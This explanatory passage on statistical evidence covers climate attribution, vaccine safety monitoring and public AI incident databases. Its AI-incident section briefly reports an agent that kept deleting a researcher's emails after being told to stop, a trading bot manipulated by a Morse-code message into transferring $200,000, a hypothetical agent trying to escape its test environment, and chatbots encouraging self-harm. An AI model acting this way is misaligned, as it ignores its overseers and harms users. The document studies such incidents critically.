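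The main result is the probability ratio, PR = p₁ ÷ p₀. p₁ is the probability of such an event in a given year in today's climate, and p₀ is its probability in a climate without human emissions, often approximated by the late 19th-century climate. In December 2015, heavy rain during Storm Desmond flooded northern England and Scotland. Researchers estimated that such rain now has a one in five chance of occurring each year, and would have had about a one in ten chance without climate change. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.5.

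For heat, the ratio depends heavily on how extreme the event is. Suppose the hottest day of the year in an invented city used to average 28°C and now averages 30°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C in both periods. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, a day reaching 32°C has become about 7 times as likely, but a day reaching 36°C about 43 times as likely, though the warming is 2°C in both cases. The group therefore also reports how much hotter climate change made the event, which depends less on how extreme the event is.

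The protocol has eight steps:

1. The team decides whether to study the event, because of the deaths or losses it caused or because someone such as a national weather service asks. The answer it expects should play no part.
2. It defines the event by a measurement, a place and a period, such as the highest three-day rainfall on the US Gulf Coast.
3. It fits a statistical curve to past measurements to estimate how common such events are now and whether there is a trend.
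4. It tests climate models against the measurements and drops those that can't reproduce this kind of extreme. If fewer than two models pass, it does not make a firm claim.
5. It uses the remaining models to compare the probability with and without human influence.
6. It combines the models with the measurements, unless the two contradict each other.
7. It looks at who was exposed and how well prepared they were. In a drought in São Paulo, rainfall showed no trend, but the city was using far more water.
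8. It publishes the result, with the same effort whatever the answer.

Philip and colleagues recommend having templates ready for four possible answers about how climate change affected an event's likelihood: more likely, less likely, no change, and unable to tell. A cold spell in Peru in 2013, for example, had become about 12 times less likely. A Mediterranean heatwave in 2017 illustrates "unable to tell", because the models did not simulate regional heat well enough for a formal answer. The "no change" example, a 2015 drought in Ethiopia, is less convincing. The probability ratio could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 5, so climate change might have made such a drought three times rarer or five times as common, which sounds more like "unable to tell".

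### Selection and models

One objection to these studies is that the choice of events biases the overall picture. If climate change makes some kind of disaster rarer, there will be fewer to study. News coverage also favours some regions over others, and sudden disasters over slow ones. Philip and colleagues accept this objection. They recommend choosing events by their impact, including losses as a share of the population so that large countries don't dominate, and recording why the team chose each one. This helps with the bias from news coverage, but not with the bias from disasters becoming rarer. The share of published studies that find an influence of climate change is therefore a poor measure of how much of the world's weather climate change has made worse.

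The group also has a stake in how people react to its results, which is a good reason to want the method fixed in advance. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution*, a companion to the protocol, lists building support for cutting emissions among the uses of rapid studies. It also explains that the group does rapid studies only of types of events it has experience with, and works more slowly on others.

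Climate models showed India's hottest afternoons of the year warming strongly, while measurements showed no trend, probably because irrigation and air pollution had cooled the land. The researchers therefore did not use those models. In 2019, Bellprat and colleagues argued for adjusting models so that their trends and variability match the measurements. Philip and colleagues replied that adjusted models could no longer provide an independent check on whether emissions explain the measured trend. Their reply is sound, but independence doesn't help if all the models share the same fault.

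### The heatwave that broke the curve

In late June 2021, the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada had its highest temperatures on record. The village of Lytton reached 49.6°C on 29 June, and a wildfire largely destroyed it soon afterwards. The heat killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia alone.

The rapid study came out on 7 July, according to Axios' *Study* (2021), eight days after the Lytton record. World Weather Attribution's *Western North American extreme heat virtually impossible without human-caused climate change* estimated that the heatwave was a one-in-1,000-year event in today's climate and would have been at least 150 times rarer without climate change. It also estimated that climate change had made the heatwave about 2°C hotter.

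These figures depended on whether the team included the heatwave itself when fitting the curve. The team had defined the event by the temperature on the hottest day of the year, averaged over an area including Seattle, Portland and Vancouver. In 2021 that was 39.7°C, and the previous record was 34.0°C. The team normally leaves the event out of the fit, because including the extreme that prompted the study would exaggerate the trend. This time the resulting curve had an upper limit of about 35.5°C, which implied that the heatwave was impossible with or without climate change. The probability ratio was therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

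The journal version, *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022), describes two ways to handle the 2021 temperature. The team could leave it out but accept only curves that allowed it to happen. That fitted the earlier years noticeably worse and made the heatwave rarer than once in 10,000 years. The team chose instead to include it, which gave the figure of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. The measurements alone then gave a probability ratio of 390, with a range from 3.2 to infinity, and combining them with 21 models produced the "at least 150".

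The journal published this version in December 2022, seventeen months after the rapid study, with the same main estimates. The matching estimates show that the team had not made a slip in its hurry, but they are not independent confirmation, because the same people used the same method. The team did become more cautious in its wording. In July 2021 it called its chosen curve part of "the most realistic statistical analysis", but in the journal version it acknowledged that none of the three options was fully satisfying.

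The forecast changed in a similar way. The summary of the rapid study estimated that such a heatwave would happen every 5 to 10 years once the world is 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, but gave no uncertainty range. In the journal version, the best estimate is that it would become 175 times as likely as now, but the lower limit is only 3 times, or about once in 330 years.

Both versions leave open why the heat was so extreme. It may have been very bad luck on top of a warmer climate. The affected area covers about 1.5% of the world's land, so there are at least 60 areas of that size, and a one in 1,000 year heatwave should strike one of them roughly every 15 years. Alternatively, dry soil or changes in the winds may have amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves. In that case the curve describes a different kind of event from this one, and the one in 1,000 year estimate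 means little.

### Changing the plan after seeing the data

RECOVERY's investigators also had to depart from their plan. By chance, the patients on dexamethasone were 1.1 years older on average than those on usual care, and older patients are more likely to die. The first analysis plan did not correct for age, so the investigators added a correction when they noticed the imbalance. Without the correction, the overall death rate on dexamethasone was 0.89 times the rate on usual care, with a range from about 0.81 to 0.98. Chance would produce a difference that large about 1.5% of the time, which is above the 1% threshold the investigators had used to plan the trial's size. With the correction, the ratio is 0.83 and the probability is below 0.1%.

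The correction was reasonable, because the imbalance had made the drug look worse than it was. Horby and colleagues disclosed the correction and put the uncorrected results in an appendix, so readers can see how much difference it made. For patients on ventilators, even the uncorrected gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The heatwave team also disclosed its choice, but the effect is harder to check. The protocol published in 2020 already instructed researchers in this situation to leave out the event's value but require a curve that allows the event to happen. The journal version of the heatwave study treats this as an alternative to the standard approach and reports how rare the heatwave was under that curve, but gives no probability ratio for it. Rarer heat usually gives a larger ratio, so following the published instruction would probably have produced an even more dramatic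 headline. The team's choice may well have been the cautious one, but readers need both results to be sure.

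## Vaccine safety reports and the difference between counts and rates

RECOVERY's investigators knew how many patients they had assigned to each drug, so they could calculate death rates. People monitoring rare vaccine side effects often start with only a count, such as the number of reports of blood clots or heart inflammation, and have no denominator to turn it into a rate.

### Two US systems

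The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the CDC and the FDA, is a passive system. *Meningococcal Vaccination*, a 2020 set of recommendations by the government's vaccine advisers, says that VAERS accepts reports from anyone and that officials want them even from people who are unsure whether the vaccine was responsible. For COVID-19 vaccines, the emergency authorisations also required vaccine providers to report every death and serious event after vaccination, whatever the cause. VAERS can therefore pick up a rare problem quickly, but it can't establish that a vaccine caused it.

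The Vaccine Safety Datalink is an active system in which eight health care organisations work with the CDC to search the medical and vaccine records of about 10 million people a year, or 3% of the US population. Researchers know who got which vaccine and when, so they can calculate rates, including for illnesses that nobody had connected with a vaccine. However, a side effect that affects one person in a million would produce only about ten cases even if everyone in the Datalink were vaccinated.

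A signal (a pattern that deserves investigation) usually starts in VAERS. Officials notice that one kind of event is unusually common in the reports about a vaccine, request medical records to confirm the diagnoses, and then check for the same pattern in a population of known size. In 1998 and 1999, VAERS received more reports than expected of a dangerous bowel obstruction in babies given RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine. Jablonowski, a witness critical of the agencies, told a Senate hearing that a multi-state investigation then found 20 to 30 times the expected risk in the two weeks after the first dose.

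Signals can also start in the Datalink. CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe* reports that the CDC noticed more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new shingles vaccine than after the older one. A full study confirmed a raised risk. In a March letter, Johnson (2026), a Republican senator who chairs an investigation into vaccine safety, describes a Datalink signal for strokes in older people after a 2022 COVID-19 booster. He writes that the signal led the CDC to check VAERS.

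### What a count is made of

Three numbers determine how many reports arrive:

reports = doses given × events per dose × share of events reported

Suppose people receive 10 million doses, a seizure follows 20 in every million, and someone reports a quarter of those seizures. That makes 10 × 20 × 0.25 = 50 reports. A change in any one of the three numbers can double the count:

| | Doses (millions) | Seizures per million doses | Share reported | Reports |
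|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 20 | 25% | 50 |
| Twice as many doses | 20 | 20 | 25% | 100 |
| Twice as many seizures per dose | 10 | 40 | 25% | 100 |
| Twice the share reported | 10 | 20 | 50% | 100 |

Reports of seizures after vaccination can rise because more doses were given, because there were more seizures per dose, or because a larger share of seizures was reported. Only a rise in seizures per dose could mean that the vaccine is more dangerous than it seemed. The share reported is the hardest of the three to find out, and it changes with the news. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a 2026 study of 21 years of VAERS reports, warns that public attention stimulates reporting, particularly during the COVID-19 campaign. The latest counts are also too low because some reports arrive late. Counts of AI incidents likewise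 depend on how often people use a system, how often its use leads to an incident, and what share of incidents is reported. Outsiders seldom know how often people use a system.

Some events that follow vaccination would have happened without it. Researchers can estimate how many by multiplying the number of people vaccinated by the length of time after vaccination and by the usual rate of the event. An FDA staff review that Johnson released in May 2026 cites between 0.3 and 3.6 sudden cardiac deaths a year per 100,000 people under 35. If 10 million people in that age group get a dose and researchers count deaths over the next 14 days, the count covers 10 million × 14 ÷ 365, or about 384,000 person-years. Between 1 and 14 sudden cardiac deaths should occur in that time by coincidence alone.

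Whether ten observed deaths are more than expected therefore depends on the background rate. Ten is almost nine times the expected number at the low end of the range, but less than the expected number at the high end. If the ten are reports and people reported only half of the deaths, the true number is 20, which is above the whole range, though chance could still explain the excess over the high end.

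The method works better for illnesses with well-measured rates. *Cohort profile* describes a study in British Columbia that used pre-pandemic records to predict how many cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) would occur after vaccination. More cases than predicted occurred after second doses of the mRNA vaccines (Pfizer's and Moderna's), especially among young men who got Moderna's. In a further analysis, the estimated odds of myocarditis after Moderna's vaccine were 2.78 times those after Pfizer's (range 1.67 to 4.62). These results supported a recommendation that younger people get Pfizer's.

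### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's one-dose COVID-19 vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) cited six cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, a clot in the veins that drain the brain, among more than 6.8 million doses given. All six people also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots.

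Six cases of the clot alone would have been weak evidence. Suppose ten people in a million normally get such a clot each year. Among 6.8 million people followed for 14 days, we would expect about 2.6 cases by coincidence, and the chance of six or more would be about 5%. But clots use up platelets only in unusual conditions, so a clot with low platelets is much rarer. If one in ten of these clots normally came with low platelets, the expected number would be 0.26, and the chance of six or more would be about one in 3 million. The real chance was probably even smaller, because many of the 6.8 million had been vaccinated for less than two weeks and some cases may have gone unreported.

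The cases were also alike. According to the joint statement, all six were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination. European regulators had already linked the same combination to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors needed to know quickly because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these patients worse.

The CDC's vaccine advisory committee met on 14 April but did not reach a decision, and POZ reported that the committee would meet again on 23 April. In the meantime, the CDC looked for more cases and reviewed their medical records. By the second meeting it had confirmed 15 cases, all in women, three of whom had died. The count was now two and a half times as high, while the number of doses had grown by less than a fifth, to nearly 8 million. The count rose this much without the vaccine becoming more dangerous, because doctors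 now knew what to look for, some recently vaccinated people had since fallen ill, and the CDC was also counting clots outside the brain.

The committee voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination of all adults, and the agencies ended the pause the same day, adding a warning about the clots. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) explained the reasoning in the CDC's weekly bulletin. They estimated that a million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 would lead to about 7 clotting cases but prevent 297 hospital admissions and 6 deaths from COVID-19. In older women, they expected only about 1 clotting case per million doses. This comparison favours the vaccine because it assumes the alternative is no vaccine, but by late April most American women could get an mRNA vaccine instead. In December 2021 the committee advised people to prefer the mRNA vaccines.

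### Weekly searches of medical records

The Datalink's researchers could look for adverse events without waiting for reports. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (Klein, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes weekly analyses of 23 serious outcomes, with the threshold for a signal fixed in advance. Between 14 December 2020 and 26 June 2021, 6.2 million people in the eight health plans received 11.8 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines.

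People who choose vaccination differ from people who don't in health and many other ways. The main analysis therefore compared vaccinated people with each other, matching those who were 1 to 21 days past a dose on a given day with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs. If a vaccine causes strokes within three weeks, the group with the more recent dose should have a higher rate of strokes. A side effect that lasts longer than three weeks would raise the rate in both groups, and this comparison could miss it, so the team also compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people.

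None of the 23 outcomes crossed the threshold. For ischemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery, the rate after a recent dose was 0.97 times the comparison rate, with a range from 0.87 to 1.08. For heart attacks, the ratio was 1.02.

Myocarditis didn't cross the threshold either, although the vaccines do cause it. The main analysis covered people of all ages over three weeks, which made a risk concentrated in young people in the first week harder to detect. Among people aged 12 to 39 in the week after vaccination, the rate of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) was 9.8 times as high as in the comparison period, with a range from 3.4 to 35.8. That came to about 6.3 extra cases per million doses.

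The risk per dose depends on whose doses are in the denominator. In a staff email titled *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad (2025) cited 200 to 330 cases of myocarditis per million doses in the highest-risk groups. That is at least 30 times the Datalink's figure, but the Datalink's average includes women, people in their thirties and first doses, so the figures conflict much less than they seem to.

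### Masked signals

Officials can also use statistics to look for signals within VAERS, but the FDA's method performed badly in 2021. It compared how common an event was among one vaccine's reports with how common it was in the whole database. Suppose myocarditis makes up 1% of a new vaccine's reports and 0.2% of reports for older vaccines. With 2,000 reports for the new vaccine and 10,000 for the older ones, the share in the whole database is 0.33%, so the new vaccine's share is three times as high. Now suppose there are two new vaccines, each with 100,000 reports, and myocarditis makes up 1% of the reports for both. The share in the whole database rises to 0.96%, and each new vaccine's share is only 1.04 times as high, an effect statisticians call masking.

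Johnson reports in a letter of June 2026 that on 1 March 2021 Ana Szarfman, an FDA expert on the method, warned senior officials about masking. Later that month Szarfman sent them an analysis that used a newer method and found 49 examples of extreme masking and more than 20 signals for serious events. Johnson says officials told her to stop and kept using the old method, and calls this a cover-up. The BMJ published its own investigation in September 2026.

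In *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris said that if officials understood the problem and still discouraged alternatives, this "deserves serious scrutiny". She also pointed out that one method's failure did not mean the whole safety system had failed, and that other analyses of VAERS and other systems had identified myocarditis during 2021.

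The hidden signals, which included Bell's palsy (a facial paralysis) and pulmonary infarction (which usually follows a clot in the lungs), were not established side effects. Klein and colleagues searched the Datalink for Bell's palsy and lung clots and found no signal for either. That is reassuring about the vaccines, but officials didn't have those results in March 2021 and had good reason to try the newer method.

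### Death counts without a denominator

In the May 2026 letter, Johnson argued that the raw number of reports should have been enough to raise the alarm. At the time, VAERS listed 39,077 deaths worldwide after COVID-19 vaccination, 9,329 of them within two days.

About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If people with that death rate receive 500 million doses, nearly 25,000 will die within two days of a dose by coincidence (500 million × 0.009 × 2 ÷ 365). The true number could be lower, since doctors seldom vaccinate people who are close to death, or higher, since many doses went to the elderly. Either way, 9,329 reports from around the world are no evidence of a raised death rate. The clustering of reports soon after vaccination is only weak evidence of one, because families and doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine when someone dies the next day than a month later.

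Johnson also cited an older study that found VAERS receives less than 1% of adverse events. That figure covers minor complaints as well as serious ones. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that people are more likely to report serious events, and providers had to report deaths after COVID-19 vaccination. Some websites nevertheless multiplied VAERS deaths among young people by 41 to allow for under-reporting, and claimed that Pfizer's vaccine would kill 5,248 children. Adjusting for under-reporting gives an estimate of all deaths after vaccination, including those the vaccine did not cause.

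### Ten deaths or seven

On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine regulator, told staff that at least 10 children had died "after and because of" COVID-19 vaccination. He said this was an underestimate, because filing a report is tedious and the reviewers had given vaccines the benefit of the doubt. He said that vaccine regulation "may have harmed more children than we saved", but conceded that the FDA did not know whether it had.

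The FDA staff review behind this claim is dated a week later. Medical officers read every report to VAERS of a US death under the age of 18, up to August 2025, and judged each one as a group using a World Health Organization scale:

| Link to the vaccine | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| Probable | 2 |
| Possible | 5 |
| Unlikely | 62 |
| Impossible to assess | 27 |
| Total | 96 |

On this scale, "possible" means the timing fits but disease or another drug could also explain the death. Prasad counted such cases as deaths caused by the vaccine, which the scale does not support. His total of ten seems to have come from the staff. An appendix heading in the review still lists eight possible cases alongside the two probable ones, and Johnson reports that officials reclassified three deaths by 5 December, for reasons that are still unclear. Tracy Beth Høeg, the FDA adviser who started the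 inquiry, also tells critics in *new information on 10 deaths in children* that career staff did the analysis.

Twelve former FDA commissioners objected to Prasad's claim and to the stricter vaccine rules he proposed based on it, according to CIDRAP's *Former FDA heads, Sen Cassidy push back on FDA official’s claim*. A government spokesperson told KFF Health News that the email pointed towards a "higher standard" of evidence and that supporting data would follow (*Inside the FDA’s Vaccine Uproar*). After the review came out, CIDRAP's opinion piece *Manufacturing a scandal* accused Prasad of misrepresenting it. The staff had made no claim about whether the vaccines did more harm than good and had recommended no change in who should get them.

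But five of the seven probable or possible deaths in the review involved myocarditis. The staff recommended the FDA's strongest type of warning because the vaccines' labels mentioned myocarditis but not that it could be fatal. *COVID coverup* (Thacker, 2026), an article hostile to the FDA, reported in October 2026 that the agency had still not acted on the recommendation.

The opinion piece also makes the risk look tiny by comparing the seven deaths with more than 138 million doses distributed for children under 12, although six of the seven children were 13 or older. Its Korean evidence is more useful. National surveillance found 184 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis, and no deaths, after 8.1 million doses given to adolescents. The true risk could still be as high as about one death per 2.7 million doses. At that rate, the tens of millions of doses given to American teenagers would produce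 several deaths, so the Korean result doesn't contradict the US case reports.

VAERS reports can occasionally give a rough measure of risk, as they did with the Johnson & Johnson clots, which were so distinctive that coincidence could explain very few of them. Fatal myocarditis is harder to measure this way because viruses also cause it, and at least one of the seven children had signs of such an infection. The reports were a good reason to warn doctors, but finding out how often the vaccine kills would require comparing complete records for vaccinated and unvaccinated children.

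FDA scientists used millions of patient records to study the safety of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines, and found serious side effects to be very rare. ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, says that officials blocked publication of several of these studies and that the health department confirmed this. Journals had already accepted two of the COVID-19 papers when the scientists received orders to withdraw them in October 2025, a month before Prasad's email.

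## AI incident databases

FDA scientists could check VAERS reports against millions of patient records. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records for AI systems, so outsiders rely on a few public databases that collect reports of failures, mostly from the news.

### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database is the best known of these databases. The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor started it as a spreadsheet in 2018. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that the idea came from aviation, which became safer by recording and studying its accidents. The database opened to the public in November 2020. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs it.

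*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The system may have worked exactly as designed, as when a criminal uses it to clone someone's voice.

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, through a web form. An editor then checks that it describes a specific event in which someone or something was harmed or nearly harmed, and that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the database already has an entry for the incident, the editor adds the report to it. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, the editor files the regulator's notice under the same incident as the first article.

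If the event is new, the editor gives it a number, a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also tags who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which product was involved. Titles often include words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" because the editors summarise what sources claim and do not investigate. The date should be the day of the event, but if nobody knows that, it may be the date of a lawsuit or of the article.

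An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that thrashes until a worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not. By this rule, the database would probably leave out an agent that tried to escape its test environment but was blocked by a firewall. It also normally leaves out errors that stay inside a test. Safety researchers would want to know about both kinds of near miss.

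*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Those incidents had 6,173 reports attached, the figure in the title of McGregor's 14 May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Incident numbers reached 1618 by the end of July, and the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists what seems to be number 1783. The count of incidents is probably a little lower than the highest number, since editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

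McGregor and Daniel Atherton edit the whole AI Incident Database. Its *About* page credits Atherton with submitting 3,336 reports, more than half of the total, so the contents depend heavily on what one person has read.

### Three other collections

The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall founded in 2019, also relies on people to choose and write its entries. Its name stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". It is broader than the AI Incident Database because it includes controversies, so a public dispute about a system can qualify without a specific harmful event.

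The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a more automated approach. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gets groups of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. By mid-September it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined.

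Much of the difference in size comes from duplicate entries and looser selection. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an article published a week after the first one about the same incident may start a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025, but only four separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

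The OECD monitor also lists a warning from China's security minister about AI threats, which isn't a specific event. Another entry concerns a face-search company that left over 9 million facial images in an unsecured database. The AI Incident Database would probably reject that entry, because a badly configured server exposed the images rather than the AI.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its entries from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them by the type and cause of the harm, its severity, and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. It therefore has the same gaps as the database, and finding a trend in both does not independently confirm it.

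### Ten incidents and two reviewers

A tracker that relies on a language model needs some evidence that the model classifies incidents correctly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents and then settled their disagreements. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the team compared the models' answers with those the reviewers had agreed on.

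The reviewers often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with a form of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the AI Act.

Several models did at least as well as this on severity, type of harm and cause. The AI Act classification was harder, and four of the eight models scored below zero on it, which is worse than chance. The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the ratings that differed from the reviewers' and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human benchmark on every classification.

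MIT's study is too small to establish its conclusion that the models' accuracy is comparable to people's. If a model gets eight incidents out of ten right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The team also tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. MIT acknowledges both problems and plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

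The human benchmark was also easier to beat than it sounds, because it measured how often the two reviewers agreed with each other rather than how often each matched the final answers. Suppose they agree on six incidents out of ten, and when they settle the other four, each turns out to have been right about two. Each reviewer then matches the final answers on eight incidents, but the benchmark is six. A model that gets seven right would beat the benchmark while doing worse than either reviewer.

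### What the counts show in 2026

The AI Incident Database added 108 numbered incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 from May to July. The increase of about a third in the last period does not necessarily mean that AI caused a third more harm.

Atherton (2026) warns against this in *AI Incident Roundup*, and his list of the 148 supports the warning. Only about 56 of them are dated between May and July 2026, and some go back to 2020. Fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed fake videos around its election, so he searched the local press and worked backwards. Of the 25 entries he groups under political influence, 14 are from Kosovo.

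Entries also vary enormously in scale. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved roughly 700 agents, is one incident (number 1604), and so is a photography competition in Inner Mongolia that gave first prize to an apparently AI-generated picture.

Atherton puts 11 of the 148 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, an agent reportedly kept trying to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails while the researcher was telling it to stop. In another, someone used a Morse code message to get a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The group also includes criminals who used AI to build phishing sites, so not all 11 cases involve an agent that disobeyed. Several more agent cases from late July came too late for the list.

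Agents are probably involved in more incidents than a year ago, if only because people use them far more. But the database can't show how fast the number is growing, because the October 2026 guide expanded the tags for agents without requiring editors to add them to old entries. Some of the growth in tagged incidents will therefore come from the change in tagging.

The OECD says that AI incidents appear to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is useful for understanding news coverage, but it doesn't measure safety. If incidents doubled from 100 to 200 a month while all AI stories rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the share would halve from 10% to 5%.

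### A test against California's crash reports

As with vaccine reports, the counts alone can't show how risky a system is. In April 2026 Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to get around this by borrowing from epidemiology. They would not estimate a precise rate. They would place each kind of incident in one of six phases:

1. No evidence that it has occurred.
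2. Rare.
3. Expanding rapidly, with incidents growing faster than use.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, which means steadily common.
5. Endemic but mitigated, with lower rates and less severe harm.
6. Rare because safeguards work.

To find the phase, the method first adjusts recent counts for late reports, a technique called nowcasting that epidemiologists used for COVID-19. It then divides by a measure of use, such as miles driven, and tries to remove the effect of media attention, measured by Google searches. Finally, a set of rules assigns each month a phase based on how high the adjusted rate is and whether it is rising.

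Self-driving cars allow a real test, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases once from the AI Incident Database and once from the state's collision reports, and compared the two for 85 months. (They give the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so one of these figures is wrong.)

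The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement always happens by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label 90% of days "dry", we would expect them to agree on 82% of days by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. For the cars, observed agreement was 15.3% and chance agreement was 9.7%, so kappa is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which is close to no agreement beyond chance.

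The method could not have scored well. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules assigned those months to the first phase. California had at least one collision every month, so its reports never produced that phase, and these 46 months could not match. Even if every other month had agreed, kappa would have been at most about 0.4. The delay correction doesn't change this, because it scales up the number of incidents already in the database, which was zero in those months.

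But the database also does badly on a simpler test, which is whether its monthly number of incidents rises and falls with the number of collisions. The correlation was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.20. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose over the following months because reporters were writing about self-driving cars.

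The two sources count different things, which explains some of the mismatch. The database's 75 self-driving incidents come from many places and include a complaint that Tesla had misdescribed its driver-assistance software, which is not a collision. A fairer test would have used only Californian crashes, though that would have left even more months with no incidents.

The number of incidents per mile did not settle whether the cars were getting safer. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly over that period, which Abraham and colleagues take as a sign that the incidents are explained by growing use rather than growing danger. However, if the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would occur by chance about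 27% of the time. The data are consistent with a decline, no change or even a small rise.

### Can experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues accept that their formula failed and suggest that a panel of experts decide the phase, using the database as one source. To show this could work, they read the incident reports and picked out three turning points for California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023.

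This is weak evidence because there was no panel, and the people who read the articles had just analysed the state's collision data. They say they set other data aside, but they could not deliberately forget what it showed. The turning points also reflect when companies put more cars on the road, as the paper acknowledges, rather than changes in how dangerous the cars were. A proper test would give the same articles to people who had never seen the official figures.

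The second case was deepfakes, for which no official count exists. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. Adjusted for use, deepfake incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The raw counts did not surge until 2023.

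The jump still appeared when the team varied the settings, but every version relied on the same poor measure of use. Bookmarks show what interests programmers, and most people who make deepfakes probably use an app or a website. The paper links the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, over a year after the jump. The six-phase rules gave the answer "endemic but mitigated", which the team changed to "unmitigated" based on its own opinion. The change may well be right, since the team knew of no intervention that had clearly worked.

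People want such verdicts. In early February 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a blog post for the database, covered 108 new entries and described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning, but McGregor, who is one of them, listed the same article two months later among the database's achievements.

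### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues have the analyst start from a narrower question, specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using official data if possible and otherwise combining partial sources or asking experts. If the highest plausible value is more than a hundred times the lowest, the analyst gives no estimate.

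The result is one of four labels, or "unclassifiable" when the data can't separate them. If harm per exposure is rising, the problem is "escalating" when exposure is growing or steady, and "concentrating" when exposure is shrinking. If harm per exposure is falling, the problem is "mitigating" when exposure is growing, and "receding" when exposure is steady or shrinking.

Their main example is how many times a year a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when US users seek its support.

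The estimate begins with the number of people in the US who use chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. It had also published test results from which Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often its models responded badly: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots:

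| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
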